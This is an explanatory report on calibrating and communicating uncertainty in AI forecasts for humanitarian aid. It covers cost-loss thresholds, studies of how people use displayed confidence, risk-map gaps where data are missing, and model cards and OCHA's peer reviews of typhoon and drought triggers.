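A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. All four points for this model would lie below it, because the model overstates the risk at every level. The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number:

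expected calibration error = Σ (forecasts in group ÷ all forecasts) × |stated probability − observed frequency|

Here it is about 9 percentage points.

A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing between districts. Floods followed 14% of the 360 forecasts, so a model that gave a 14% chance every time would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model separates risky cases from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for no flood), so lower scores are better. The constant forecast would score 0.122 and the invented model 0.111. Replacing the invented model's stated probabilities with the observed frequencies would improve its score to 0.100, though an evaluator should confirm the gain on new forecasts.

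Sialelli and colleagues recommend trying this kind of correction before retraining a model, because it takes little computation. They also warn that a model can be calibrated on average worldwide but overconfident in particular regions. An agency working in one river basin needs a reliability diagram for that basin, or at least for similar ones.

### When is a probability high enough to act on?

An official can compare a calibrated probability with the cost of acting. The standard rule in decision theory, from which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also starts, is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that acting costs C, that it prevents a loss of L if a flood comes, and that the chance of a flood is p. An agency that acts pays C whatever happens, while an agency that does nothing expects to lose p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

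C < p × L, or p > C ÷ L

If acting costs $2 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, the threshold for acting is 20%. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of a flood. An agency that believes this figure expects to gain 0.30 × 10 − 2 = $1 million by acting. But if floods follow only 15% of such forecasts, as in the table, the average result is 0.15 × 10 − 2 = −$0.5 million. The agency loses money despite applying the rule correctly, because the rule gives the best action only when the probabilities are right.

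With the table, the agency could keep using the model. Floods follow 15% of the 30% forecasts and 35% of the 50% forecasts, so with a threshold of 20%, it should act on the 50% forecasts but not the 30% ones. Over all 360 forecasts, acting at 30% and above would cost $320 million and prevent $410 million in losses. Acting only at 50% and above would cost $120 million and prevent $260 million in losses, leaving the agency $50 million better off than acting at 30% and above. For a 30% forecast, an official would probably learn most from seeing how often floods had followed similar forecasts (15 times in 100) next to the 20% threshold.

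The rule treats each decision in isolation, but an agency may have only enough money to act once in a season. If saving the money for a later flood offers an expected net gain of $1.5 million, acting now must offer more than that, so the threshold rises to (2 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 35%.

Adding up losses in money also hides who bears them. A flood that destroys $10 million worth of warehouses counts for ten times as much as one that destroys $1 million worth of homes, even if those homes are all that several thousand families own. An agency that promised to help according to need would have to give the families' losses more weight, which would lower the threshold for their district.

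False alarms do harm beyond the money spent. People who leave home for nothing may ignore the next warning, and a minister may have to defend the decision in public. If each false alarm does extra harm worth F, the threshold becomes (C + F) ÷ (L + F). If F is $1 million, the threshold is 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. Choosing a value for F is a political judgement, and officials may set it too high because a false alarm embarrasses them, while a missed flood mainly hurts other people.

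Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, there will be no flood after about four in five of its 20% forecasts. An agency that sets its trigger at 20% should explain this to donors and communities in advance, or they may take the first few false alarms as proof that the model has failed.

### Estimating uncertainty for each cell of a map

A map may have millions of cells, each of which needs its own estimate. The table describes four common ways of producing them.

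| Method | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic outputs | The model gives each possible label a probability | Nothing without correction, and modern neural networks are usually overconfident |
| Ensemble | Several versions of a model estimate the same cell, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty | Nothing, because the versions can share the same mistake |
| Quantile regression | The model predicts the low and high ends of a range | Nothing, and a range meant to contain 90% of true values may contain far fewer |
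| Conformal prediction | The map maker sets the width of the ranges from the model's errors on cells with known values | The ranges contain the true value as often as promised, on average, if the known cells are like the rest |

Ensembles are popular because they need no change to the model. Sialelli and colleagues describe a global map of tree height made by running ten versions of a model over the whole world. However, the versions in an ensemble are often trained on the same data. If those data contain no timber houses, for example, all the versions may misjudge them in the same way, and their agreement will look like certainty.

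Conformal prediction is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model estimates the number of damaged buildings in each cell, and field teams count the true number in 99 cells. The map maker ranks the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 12 buildings. For each new estimate, the range from 12 below to 12 above then has at least a 90% chance of containing the true number.

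As *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (2024) explains, this guarantee holds only if the known cells and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that there is no systematic difference between them. Maps often break this condition because neighbouring cells resemble each other and field teams tend to visit places they can reach. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the range is useful, since a range from no damaged buildings to all of them would always contain the true value.

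The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole dataset, a weakness that *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) aims to address. Suppose 80% of a map's cells are in towns. If the ranges contain the true number in 97.5% of town cells but only 60% of rural ones, the overall figure is 90%, as promised. For a relief team in a village, the ranges would be far less reliable than the map's documentation implied. Researchers have developed versions that adapt to local conditions, but Sialelli and colleagues consider making them work for global maps an open problem.

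Some published maps include confidence figures that users should not read as the probability that a label is correct. WorldCereal, a global crop map, has a confidence layer based on the model's probability for the winning label. Its makers state that the layer "does not reflect actual accuracy", but a user who opens only the map file may not see that warning.

Donors and ministers mostly see totals, whose uncertainty they cannot work out from the individual cells. Suppose each of 10,000 cells has a typical error (standard deviation) of two damaged buildings. If the errors were independent, most would cancel out, and the total would have a typical error of 2 × √10,000 = 200 buildings. But errors on a map tend to occur together, because the same cloud or the same gap in the training data affects many cells. If the correlation between any two cells' errors is ρ, the typical error of the total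 is

2 × √[10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × ρ]

A correlation of just 0.01 between errors raises the uncertainty in the damage total to about 2,000 buildings. Sialelli and colleagues cite a study of forest biomass in New York State in which shared errors contributed more uncertainty than any other source for most land parcels. Anyone who publishes a damage total should therefore calculate a separate range for it.

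### What people do with displayed confidence

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is an early comparison of confidence scores with explanations. In experiments with 72 people, participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Explanations had no visible effect, but that result came from only nine people. Showing confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate.

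*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this to people and the AI finding the same cases hard. Knowing that the AI is unsure is little help to someone who can only guess at the answer themselves. In relief work, low confidence is more useful if it prompts a call to the district or a field visit.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low. On seven, these labels were reversed, and on the other five, all advice was labelled medium confidence.

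| | Label matched the advice | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 percentage points | +2 percentage points |
| Automation bias (odds of giving up a right answer for a wrong one) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (odds of refusing a correction) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

When correct advice was labelled low-confidence, the odds that people refused it were about six times the odds that they accepted it. Refusing was reasonable, because the label gave them no reason to change their minds.

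The 20-point gain is probably close to the most that a confidence display could achieve. The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", were far more informative than ordinary calibrated probabilities. High confidence on these eight puzzles always meant a right answer, whereas a calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when it gives 90% confidence. The puzzles also came in a fixed order with fixed advice, so some of the gap between the columns may reflect how hard the puzzles were.

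Participants rated advice with high confidence as more useful (2.48 out of 4) than advice with low confidence (1.87). Their ratings differed much less between matching and misleading labels (2.21 against 2.09). An agency that asks its staff which display is most helpful may therefore choose the one that sounds most certain.

For written answers, designers must also decide whether to show one score for the whole text or mark the uncertain parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested both in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of which the model had got wrong, and could also follow links or search the web.

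| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. People who saw a score for each step agreed no more often than those who saw no score, but they followed fewer links and made fewer searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a problem, because language models are often overconfident when they estimate their own uncertainty. In a summary of field reports, linking each doubtful sentence to the original report might help more than a score, since the reader could check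 it quickly.

The wording of an uncertainty statement also affects how people respond to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged language made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. People define labels such as "high confidence" differently. Fregosi and colleagues note that 75% counted as high in one study and medium in another. An agency that uses such labels should print the percentage range beside each one.

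### When the stated confidence is wrong

People seldom notice when a model's confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, then saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the mismatch.

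| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy from AI advice |
|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 percentage points |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 percentage points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 percentage points |

When the AI's stated confidence was off by ten points, people lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. They accepted more wrong advice when it was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident.

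The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on their answers. About three-quarters now recognised the mismatch. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, so their results did not improve overall. Learning that the confidence scores were wrong also lowered their trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. A warning that a model "tends to be overconfident" may likewise lower trust in a flood forecast unless the warning comes with corrected figures.

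With enough practice, people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence, and told them the answer immediately after each judgment. By the last ten trials, people with an overconfident AI judged correctly 87% of the time and those with an underconfident one 88%, about the same as those with an AI whose confidence was neither too high nor too low (86%).

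Participants did much worse when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. Their accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The task was also easier than most real ones, because an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time from the confidence alone. A flood officer may see only a few serious warnings a year, so fifty rounds of feedback could take a whole career. The agency should therefore correct the probabilities before the officer sees them.

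### Missing data that looks like low risk

A risk map can mislead if it looks most reassuring where the data are weakest. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, describes tools that compare regions by combining records of conflict, displacement, food security and environmental conditions. Reports of displacement from remote and conflict-affected areas were often late or incomplete, and the risk indicators for those areas sometimes looked lower than actual conditions justified. In several cases, the areas with the weakest data were also among the most vulnerable. Analysts learned to flag these areas for closer review.

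Utkar is a content writer at Omdena, which builds such tools and has little to gain from exaggerating this weakness. That makes the admission more believable than the article's claims about earlier warnings. But Utkar does not give figures or name the areas, so readers cannot tell how often the problem occurs or how large it is.

The same problem arises in forecasting atrocities. In a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health article on uncertain data, a graduate trainee who worked on early-warning maps for South Sudan warns that early-warning systems often turn probabilities into risk maps that look definitive. The trainee also describes how uneven reporting distorts the data. These are reflections and do not include a documented case of a map that missed an attack.

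Suppose two districts each suffer 20 attacks a month, but local groups record 80% of the attacks in the first and only 20% in the second. The database will contain 16 attacks for the first district and 4 for the second, and a model that learns from it will rate the second as four times safer. The model's reliability diagram could still look perfect if the evaluator checked its forecasts against the same records. If reporting stops in a district and someone enters the missing months as zeros, the district will look peaceful.

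Map makers can prevent part of this by showing what evidence supports the uncertainty estimates in each area. Sialelli and colleagues suggest publishing a second map that separates places where someone has verified the estimates, places where only an indirect test was possible, and places with neither. An indirect test withholds a whole region from training, then checks whether the model's uncertainty rises there and still matches its errors. An agency could use the two maps together.

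| Evidence for the area | Marking on the risk map | What a planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with local observations | Solid colour | Use the forecast with its local error rate |
| Test on a similar region withheld from training | Colour with hatching | Look for local confirmation before relying on it |
| Neither | Grey, with the label "risk unknown" | Contact local staff or send a team |

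The grey should not resemble the palest colour on the risk scale, or readers may take it for the lowest risk. They may misread a blank area the same way. Leaving the area blank also hides any estimate the model made, so the map could show that estimate when a reader selects the area.

Software can find some of the doubtful areas by measuring how much a place's inputs differ from those in the training data. This would catch an unfamiliar landscape, but it could easily miss a district where the rainfall, roads and population look ordinary and nobody is reporting attacks. The map therefore also needs to show how many sources are still reporting from each district and when the last report arrived, so that a planner can tell whether a month with no recorded attacks was peaceful or attacks may have gone unreported.

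## What do model cards and independent reviews reveal before a model is used?

A planner who learns that nobody has tested a forecast in one district will probably also want to know the model's intended purpose, which disasters it has missed and who else has examined it. Developers can record much of this in a model card, a short structured document stating a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Wenink's *Model cards for Model Reporting* quotes their definition, under which a card reports test results for a variety of conditions, such as different places or groups of people.

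Developers normally write the model cards, so they decide which failures to mention. An independent reviewer can ask about failures they omitted. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of OCHA, combines a model card with two outside reviews in its Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics.

### The framework's five documents

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), a draft for comment, noted that aid agencies had no common standard for judging a model's technical quality, and that technical specialists might overlook the harm from a false alarm or a missed crisis. After trying the review process on two models, the Centre concluded that the process focused too much on technical documentation and risked neglecting issues that mattered for decisions. In March 2020 the Centre introduced a five-step version in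 which each step produces a document.

| Document | Who completes it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The organisation submitting the model | What is the model for, how did its developers build and test it, and is it ready to run? |
| Model evaluation matrix | An outside technical reviewer, after which the organisation replies | What are the model's strengths and weaknesses, and what is the organisation doing about them? |
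| Implementation plan | The organisation that will act on the output | What will people do when the model gives a certain result? |
| Ethical matrix | An outside ethical reviewer | Whom could the model harm, and how could the agency reduce that harm? |
| Final report | The Centre's moderator, with the reviewers | What should the developers and users change? |

The ethical reviewer needs the implementation plan because the same forecast can support different decisions. If a typhoon forecast only helps an agency decide where to store tarpaulins, a false alarm does little harm. A forecast that automatically releases millions of dollars has to be more reliable.

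The ethical matrix is a grid adapted from the work of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about harmful algorithms. Each row is a group with an interest in the model, such as affected people, donors or the host government, and each column is a possible problem, such as a false alarm, a missed crisis or bias. The reviewer describes each group's concerns and colours them by priority. A missed typhoon might get the most urgent colour in the row for affected people, while a false alarm might get it in the row for donors. The framework, which is advisory, suggests 17 possible issues to consider, according to Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*.

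### The Philippine typhoon trigger

A typhoon model for the Philippines was the first trigger in an OCHA anticipatory action plan to go through this peer review process. Its developer is 510, a data team at the Netherlands Red Cross. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines* explains that the model predicts damage in each municipality by combining forecasts of a typhoon's path, wind and rain with records of past storms and housing damage. Because the weather forecast contains many possible paths, the model can also estimate the chance that damage will exceed a given level. For example, if 30 of 50 paths led to severe damage to at least 5,000 homes, the estimated chance of that much damage would be 60%.

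OCHA's plan for 2021–22 covered the Bicol and Eastern Visayas regions. If the model predicted severe damage to at least 5,000 homes, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) would release up to $7.5 million, mainly to give cash to more than 250,000 people before the storm arrived.

OCHA chose the model before anyone had reviewed it under the framework. Anticipation Hub's *Impact-based forecasting for typhoons in the Philippines* describes a study that compared three candidates and recommended this one because the Red Cross had already used it several times and it could help agencies coordinate. The Centre adds that the model was free, open source and quick to set up.

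The review took almost a year, and a disaster struck in the middle of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Model card finished and OCHA's plan endorsed |
| October 2021 | Technical review and implementation plan finished |
| November 2021 | First version of the ethical matrix finished |
| December 2021 | Typhoon Rai damages 1.9 million homes without setting off the trigger |
| February 2022 | Replies to the technical review finished |
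| July 2022 | Ethical matrix updated |
| August 2022 | Final report |

Typhoon Rai strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours before it reached land, and the available weather models did not predict this in time. The same thing had happened with Typhoon Goni in 2020. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022) notes that the damage model gave no warning of an extreme event until a few hours before Goni's landfall. For Typhoon Phanfone in 2019, the forecast damage reached the trigger only 12 hours before landfall, too late for agencies to plan any action. An ordinary accuracy test might count the Phanfone forecast as a success, because the model predicted serious damage before the storm hit.

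The reviewers also found that the model predicted very low and very high damage poorly. Its weakness at the high end matters more, because the agencies need the trigger most in the worst storms. When asked about large errors, 510 explained that most came from Typhoon Haiyan, whose storm surge (seawater driven ashore by the wind) the model did not capture. An official who knew this could allow for extra damage along the coast even when the model predicted moderate total damage.

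The reviewers recommended deciding in advance what to do if the model failed, and stating how much the decision to release money depended on it. Goni had struck the year before OCHA's plan took effect, so reviewers who finished before the plan began could have made both recommendations before Rai. Better documentation would not have made Rai easier to forecast, and it is impossible to know whether agencies would have prepared a fallback in time.

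The final report also contains a confusing mistake. It recommends planning for missed typhoons because the model "does perform well in cases of rapid intensification or high damage scenarios". The word "not" is almost certainly missing, since the rest of the report describes these cases as weaknesses. A coordinator who read only that sentence could conclude that the model is reliable for the storms it handles worst.

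### What the open code did not reveal

Anyone could download and run the typhoon model, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2021) counts as a strength. However, the technical reviewer did not check the code in detail. The 2019 draft of the framework expected reviewers to reproduce a model's results where applicable. An official who hears that a model is open source and peer-reviewed might therefore assume it was checked more thoroughly than it was.

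The reviewers mostly wanted information that was not in the code. They asked where the input data came from, why 510 had chosen its algorithm, how it had selected the variables and who set the thresholds for releasing money. Those thresholds came from discussions between 510, the Centre and OCHA's Philippine office, so explaining them was partly OCHA's job.

The developers trained the model to predict the percentage of houses damaged in each municipality, but the trigger depends on the number damaged. An error of two percentage points amounts to 40 houses in a municipality of 2,000 houses, but 4,000 in a city of 200,000, which is almost enough to set off the trigger by itself. A model card could therefore report a small average error in percentage points without showing an official how often the trigger would be wrong.

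The Centre's descriptions of the output also vary. Its online summary refers to damaged buildings in one place and completely damaged houses in another, while the final report refers to severely damaged houses. These numbers could be very different after a storm that tears sheets off many roofs but flattens few homes. Similarly, the implementation plan set priorities by poverty, gender and building material, while the model used poverty, hazard data and building type. A reader of the plan might wrongly conclude that the model took account of gender.

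The reviewers also asked 510 to label each version of the model and list the data that went with it. Without such a list, someone investigating why the trigger stayed off during Rai might test a newer version and get a different answer. The review's own dates are also inconsistent, since its evaluation matrix is dated February 2021, seven months before 510 finished the model card it assesses.

The open code still helped OCHA adopt the model quickly and made it easier for others to work on improvements. UNDRR's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines* describes a later version, which 510 developed with the Centre and the ISI Foundation, a research institute. This version makes predictions for small grid squares instead of whole municipalities and performs better.

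### Two drought triggers and a displacement forecast

Missing documentation was also a problem for OCHA's drought trigger for Burkina Faso, which uses an existing seasonal rainfall forecast. The trigger releases money if the chance of below-average rain is high enough over a large enough area. In the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022) on this trigger, the reviewers could not tell why the minimum area was 10%, or exactly which thresholds applied when. They also asked why OCHA had selected four regions but not Est, which was high-risk on several factors.

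The reviewers found no information on how outsiders could learn how the trigger worked or why it had released money. OCHA could have provided this without advanced methods for explaining AI. The plan also lacked a way for people to stop a release, although an evaluation in Ethiopia had recommended one. In a country at war, officials might need to cancel aid that had become dangerous to deliver. The technical reviewer did find that OCHA had communicated the model's uncertainty clearly and that the people involved had accepted it.

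The Centre both built the Burkina Faso model and ran the review, which created a conflict of interest. Experts from a Red Cross climate centre and the British government's aid department wrote the technical and ethical assessments. Their published criticism suggests that they felt free to object.

The review in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2023) found that a forecast for Niger matched observed rainfall much better in some regions than in others. The match was weak in Maradi and Niamey. In parts of the north the correlation was low or even negative, and where it was negative, drier forecasts tended to accompany wetter weather. The forecast also divided the country into squares about five kilometres across, which the reviewer considered too fine for a model that depended mainly on rainfall.

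The Niger plan had a fallback that the Philippine plan lacked. If the forecast missed a drought, a second trigger based on observed rainfall could still release money up to a month into the rainy season. Agencies had also chosen activities that would be useful even without a drought, so the ethical reviewer considered a false alarm more tolerable than a missed drought. A typhoon plan cannot copy this trigger directly, because there may be only hours left by the time anyone observes the wind. Its fallback would probably have to be rapid aid after landfall.

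The Niger report makes another confusing error in a paragraph about false alarms, where it attributes wasted resources to a "false negative", the technical term for a missed drought. The Centre wrote these documents partly for people who don't work with models, and they are the least likely to notice the wrong term.

The Danish Refugee Council's displacement model, Foresight, went through only the first two steps. The Centre for Humanitarian Data explained in 2020 that nobody had yet defined what agencies would do with the model's forecasts, so a reviewer could not assess the ethical risks. Staff from the UN refugee agency, which had built its own displacement model for Somalia, did the technical review. They found that the developers understood and documented the model's scope well, but that limited data prevented the model from capturing sudden displacement.

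Postponing the ethical review makes sense for an experiment, but a forecast can influence decisions even if no official plan uses it to trigger action. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) publishes Foresight's predictions for 2026 and 2027, which a donor could use to shift money between countries. Reviewers could also examine such informal uses, for example by asking which budgets the forecasts influenced in the previous year.

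### Why a model's owner may leave things out

Reviewers depend on the model's owner for most of their information. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, examined this problem with the Centre's staff. Over four workshops, staff considered what model owners, reviewers and moderators might want, fear and find difficult at each stage of a review.

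Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) reports that model owners might worry about bad publicity, about exposing weaknesses elsewhere in their organisation, or about a reviewer judging the model unethical. They might also want a favourable review to attract funding. Moderators saw a risk that owners would leave unflattering facts off the model card. The participants suggested that the moderator press owners for missing information, but this works only if the moderator suspects something is missing.

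A stricter template could make omissions easier to spot. For example, it could have required the typhoon model's card to list the model's result for every typhoon since a fixed year and the hours of warning it gave. An owner who wanted to hide the late warning for Goni would then have had to leave a visible gap or enter false information.

Reviewers were volunteers working in their spare time, and both reviewers of the typhoon model were doctoral researchers. Some might be unsure whether they were supposed to run the code, and reviewers often did not learn whether anyone had followed their advice. An academic journal can refuse to publish until an author makes changes, but the framework has no such power, so an agency could receive a critical report and keep using the same trigger.

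The pilot is limited evidence of what model owners think, because the workshops relied mainly on the Centre's staff to imagine how the owners felt. Still, staff who had run several reviews were well placed to notice when owners held information back. The report also describes the organisation as "a startup preparing a product launch", a description that does not fit a UN office and was probably left over from another pilot.

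### How many reviews has the framework produced?

In June 2026 the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Science* page still invited organisations to submit models under the framework and invited experts to review them. AmeriGEOSS's *Repository for PDF files*, a copy of OCHA's document library from September 2025, lists 11 final reports.

| Type of model | Final reports |
|---|---|
| Triggers for anticipatory action | Philippines, Burkina Faso, Niger, Bangladesh, Nepal, Chad |
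| Other models | Cooper/Smith's population mobility model, Cider, INFORM Risk Index, Global Displacement Monitoring, Conflict Alert System |

Five of these reports appeared in July 2023. The most recent one in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Announcement* list, on the Conflict Alert System, dates from 26 September 2024. Publication under the framework therefore seems to have slowed or stopped. Eleven is a minimum count of the reviews, because the 2019 draft let model owners decide whether to publish their results. If owners still have that choice, the published reviews may be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

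The six published trigger reviews cover a small part of OCHA's work on anticipatory action. As of 15 November 2025, the UN's emergency fund supported 25 plans in 20 countries and had committed $124.7 million to them, according to CERF (2025). The Centre has documented some other triggers in technical notes, which help outsiders understand the method but do not provide an independent opinion.

Reviews have also tended to come late. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's page *What is anticipatory action?*, the Bangladesh plan released money in July 2020, but the report on its trigger dates from June 2023. The page also lists lessons from anticipatory action in Niger in 2022, when that review was still unfinished. A late review can't inform the original decision to rely on a trigger, though it can improve the trigger for the next season.

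### The SAFE AI Transparency Card

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer documentation template, the Transparency Card, which an organisation starts when it first considers an AI system and updates until it retires the system. The card comes in two versions. The CDAC Network, a charity, published it in May 2026 with funding from the British government.

| | Lean card | Full card |
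|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Pilots and internal tools that pose little risk | Systems that affect people's aid or safety, or use sensitive data |
| Content | Short entries that should take less than an hour in total | Detailed evidence on data, testing, suppliers, risks and community involvement |
| If the system may cross a "red line" | Switch to the full card | Stop unless the organisation can reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |

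The red lines are six questions based on the four humanitarian principles. One is whether the system could exclude some groups from aid in ways that nobody could detect and correct. Another is whether dependence on a supplier would undermine the organisation's independence.

Programme, technical and legal staff complete different parts of the card, and a named senior person signs it. In the full version, staff record the decision thresholds, the system's known limits, and each change to the system. The typhoon reviewers had to request these details, among others. Staff also record whether the supplier's contract gives the organisation a right to audit the system. For the highest-risk systems, the contract must let an outside party carry out the audit and share the findings.

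McElhinney and colleagues want organisations to publish a summary before they start using a system, so that affected people can object before it influences decisions about them. They also recommend explaining the relevant parts in local languages and through channels people already use. But the template's instruction to staff is to publish the summary "on deployment", which would be too late for such objections. The guidance and the template should give the same deadline.

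The card is not binding and does not certify a system. An organisation fills in its own card and rates its own system's risk, so it has much the same reasons to leave things out as a model owner under the UN framework. For example, an organisation that described a damage map as an internal analytical tool could use the lean card. If managers later used the map to decide which villages got help first, the guidance would require a full card, but somebody would have to notice the change. Independent verification is compulsory only for systems in the highest risk category.

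A planned public collection of cards could make such choices easier to question. For example, a donor could ask why one agency used a lean card for its damage map when another used a full card for a similar map. McElhinney and colleagues expect to build the collection in the project's next phase, and until then they encourage organisations to send their cards to the CDAC Network.

### Proposals for geospatial AI

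General templates may miss problems specific to maps. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which assesses the Bank's projects, uses AI-generated maps of land cover and buildings. It warns that a model trained on well-documented cities may fail in villages or informal settlements without any obvious sign of error. A map category may also not match what local people mean by it.

The group makes five broad proposals. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a damage map.

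| Proposal | What the documentation of a damage map could include |
|---|---|
| Document the data and methods | The source and date of each image, and who labelled the training examples |
| Test the model in different places and social settings | Results from a region whose buildings differ from those in the training data |
| Report results separately for different groups and areas | Missed damage and false alarms for timber and concrete houses, and for towns and villages |
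| Report how far people can interpret the model | Which outputs the developers can explain, and how they tested the explanations |
| Preserve the origin of the data and make results reproducible | The original images, each processing step and the version of the model |

Keeping the original satellite images has become more important because generative AI can produce convincing fakes. A relief agency could compare a suspicious image with the satellite operator's copy, whereas the other proposals mostly address honest mistakes.

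Almost all geospatial foundation models offer benchmarks, but these would meet only part of this list. A test can be fully repeatable and still include no villages like the one where an agency plans to work. The evaluators do not say who should check the documentation or what should happen if it is incomplete, so their proposals are only a starting point for a review process.

### Does documentation change decisions?

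The UN reviews are good evidence that outside readers can find problems in a model and its documentation. They also seem to help developers. Aklilu Teklesadik, who led 510's work on the typhoon model, credited the review with identifying ways to improve it for the 2022 season. But Typhoon Rai had already exposed the model's most serious weakness by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the review.

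It is less clear whether any of this changes what officials do. The published reports on the Philippines, Niger and Burkina Faso make recommendations but do not record whether officials then relied on the triggers more or less. The Partnership on AI surveyed three members of the Centre's team before its pilot and four during it, and all of them believed that their documentation improved users' trust. But these team members produced the documents themselves, and the Partnership did not survey users or check whether more trust was warranted. In an experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system hardly changed people's willingness to take its advice, so better-informed officials may not decide differently.

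Officials could rely too much on a model if they treat its model card as a seal of approval. The Centre's staff thought that some owners wanted a review to serve as one. A busy minister may remember that experts reviewed the typhoon model but forget that they found it weak in extreme storms.

Documentation is most likely to affect decisions when officials are designing a plan. They set a trigger months before the storm season, so they have time to read about past failures and apply the cost-loss rule with the model's actual error rates. They are unlikely to open a model card in the hours before landfall. The Centre's staff also wanted reviews to begin earlier, while developers were still building their models.

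Agencies could use a planning exercise to test whether model cards and reviews change decisions. In September 2022 OCHA's Philippine office ran a simulation to practise its response and see how agencies would use the model's output. Before a similar exercise, organisers could give half the planning teams the model card and review, and the other half only a short description of the model. Each team would then write a plan and face a simulated storm that strengthened too late for the forecast to catch. If the teams with the documents had prepared a fallback more often, the documents would have changed a decision that mattered when the forecast failed.

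## Who answers for a decision that rested on a model?

An agency with a well-documented model and a fallback will still sometimes miss a disaster, and the people it failed to reach will want to know why. Explaining the failure is harder when the decision rested on a model, because the people who built the model, sold its forecasts, read them and acted on them may all work for different organisations.

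### Who must explain a missed flood warning?

Holding someone accountable for a missed warning requires establishing who must explain what to whom, and what can happen afterwards. An agency that publishes a frank report on its own failure has been transparent, but it has been held accountable only if someone can question the report and act on the answers.

Suppose an agency has promised to send cash to families near a river whenever the forecast chance of a flood reaches 20%. It buys the forecasts from a supplier, which runs another company's model. One Tuesday the forecast is 15%, the analyst on duty recommends waiting, and on Saturday the river floods three villages.

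| Party | Must explain to | What it must explain | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The supplier and other users | How often the model misses floods of this size | Lost users or a correction to the model |
| Supplier | The agency | Whether it delivered the right forecast on time and passed on the model's known limits | A penalty or the end of the contract |
| Analyst | A manager | What the screen showed, what the analyst did and why | Training or discipline |
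| Agency | The villagers, the host government and the donor | Why it chose this model and trigger, and what fallback it had | Compensation, a new trigger or lost funding |
| Donor | Its parliament or board | Whether it paid for testing and a fallback | Criticism or a change of policy |

The villagers have the strongest claim to an explanation but the least power to act on one, because they cannot withdraw the agency's funding, cancel the supplier's contract or vote out a foreign donor. The agency could give them some power by putting their representatives on the panel that reviews the failure and sets the next trigger.

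A missed flood does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. If the model is calibrated, floods will follow about 15 of every 100 forecasts of 15%, and the agency decided in advance not to act on forecasts that low. Punishing the analyst would only encourage the next one to ask for cash at 10%. The developer would bear more responsibility if it had known that floods followed 40% of such forecasts and told nobody, as would the supplier if it had sent Monday's forecast on Tuesday.

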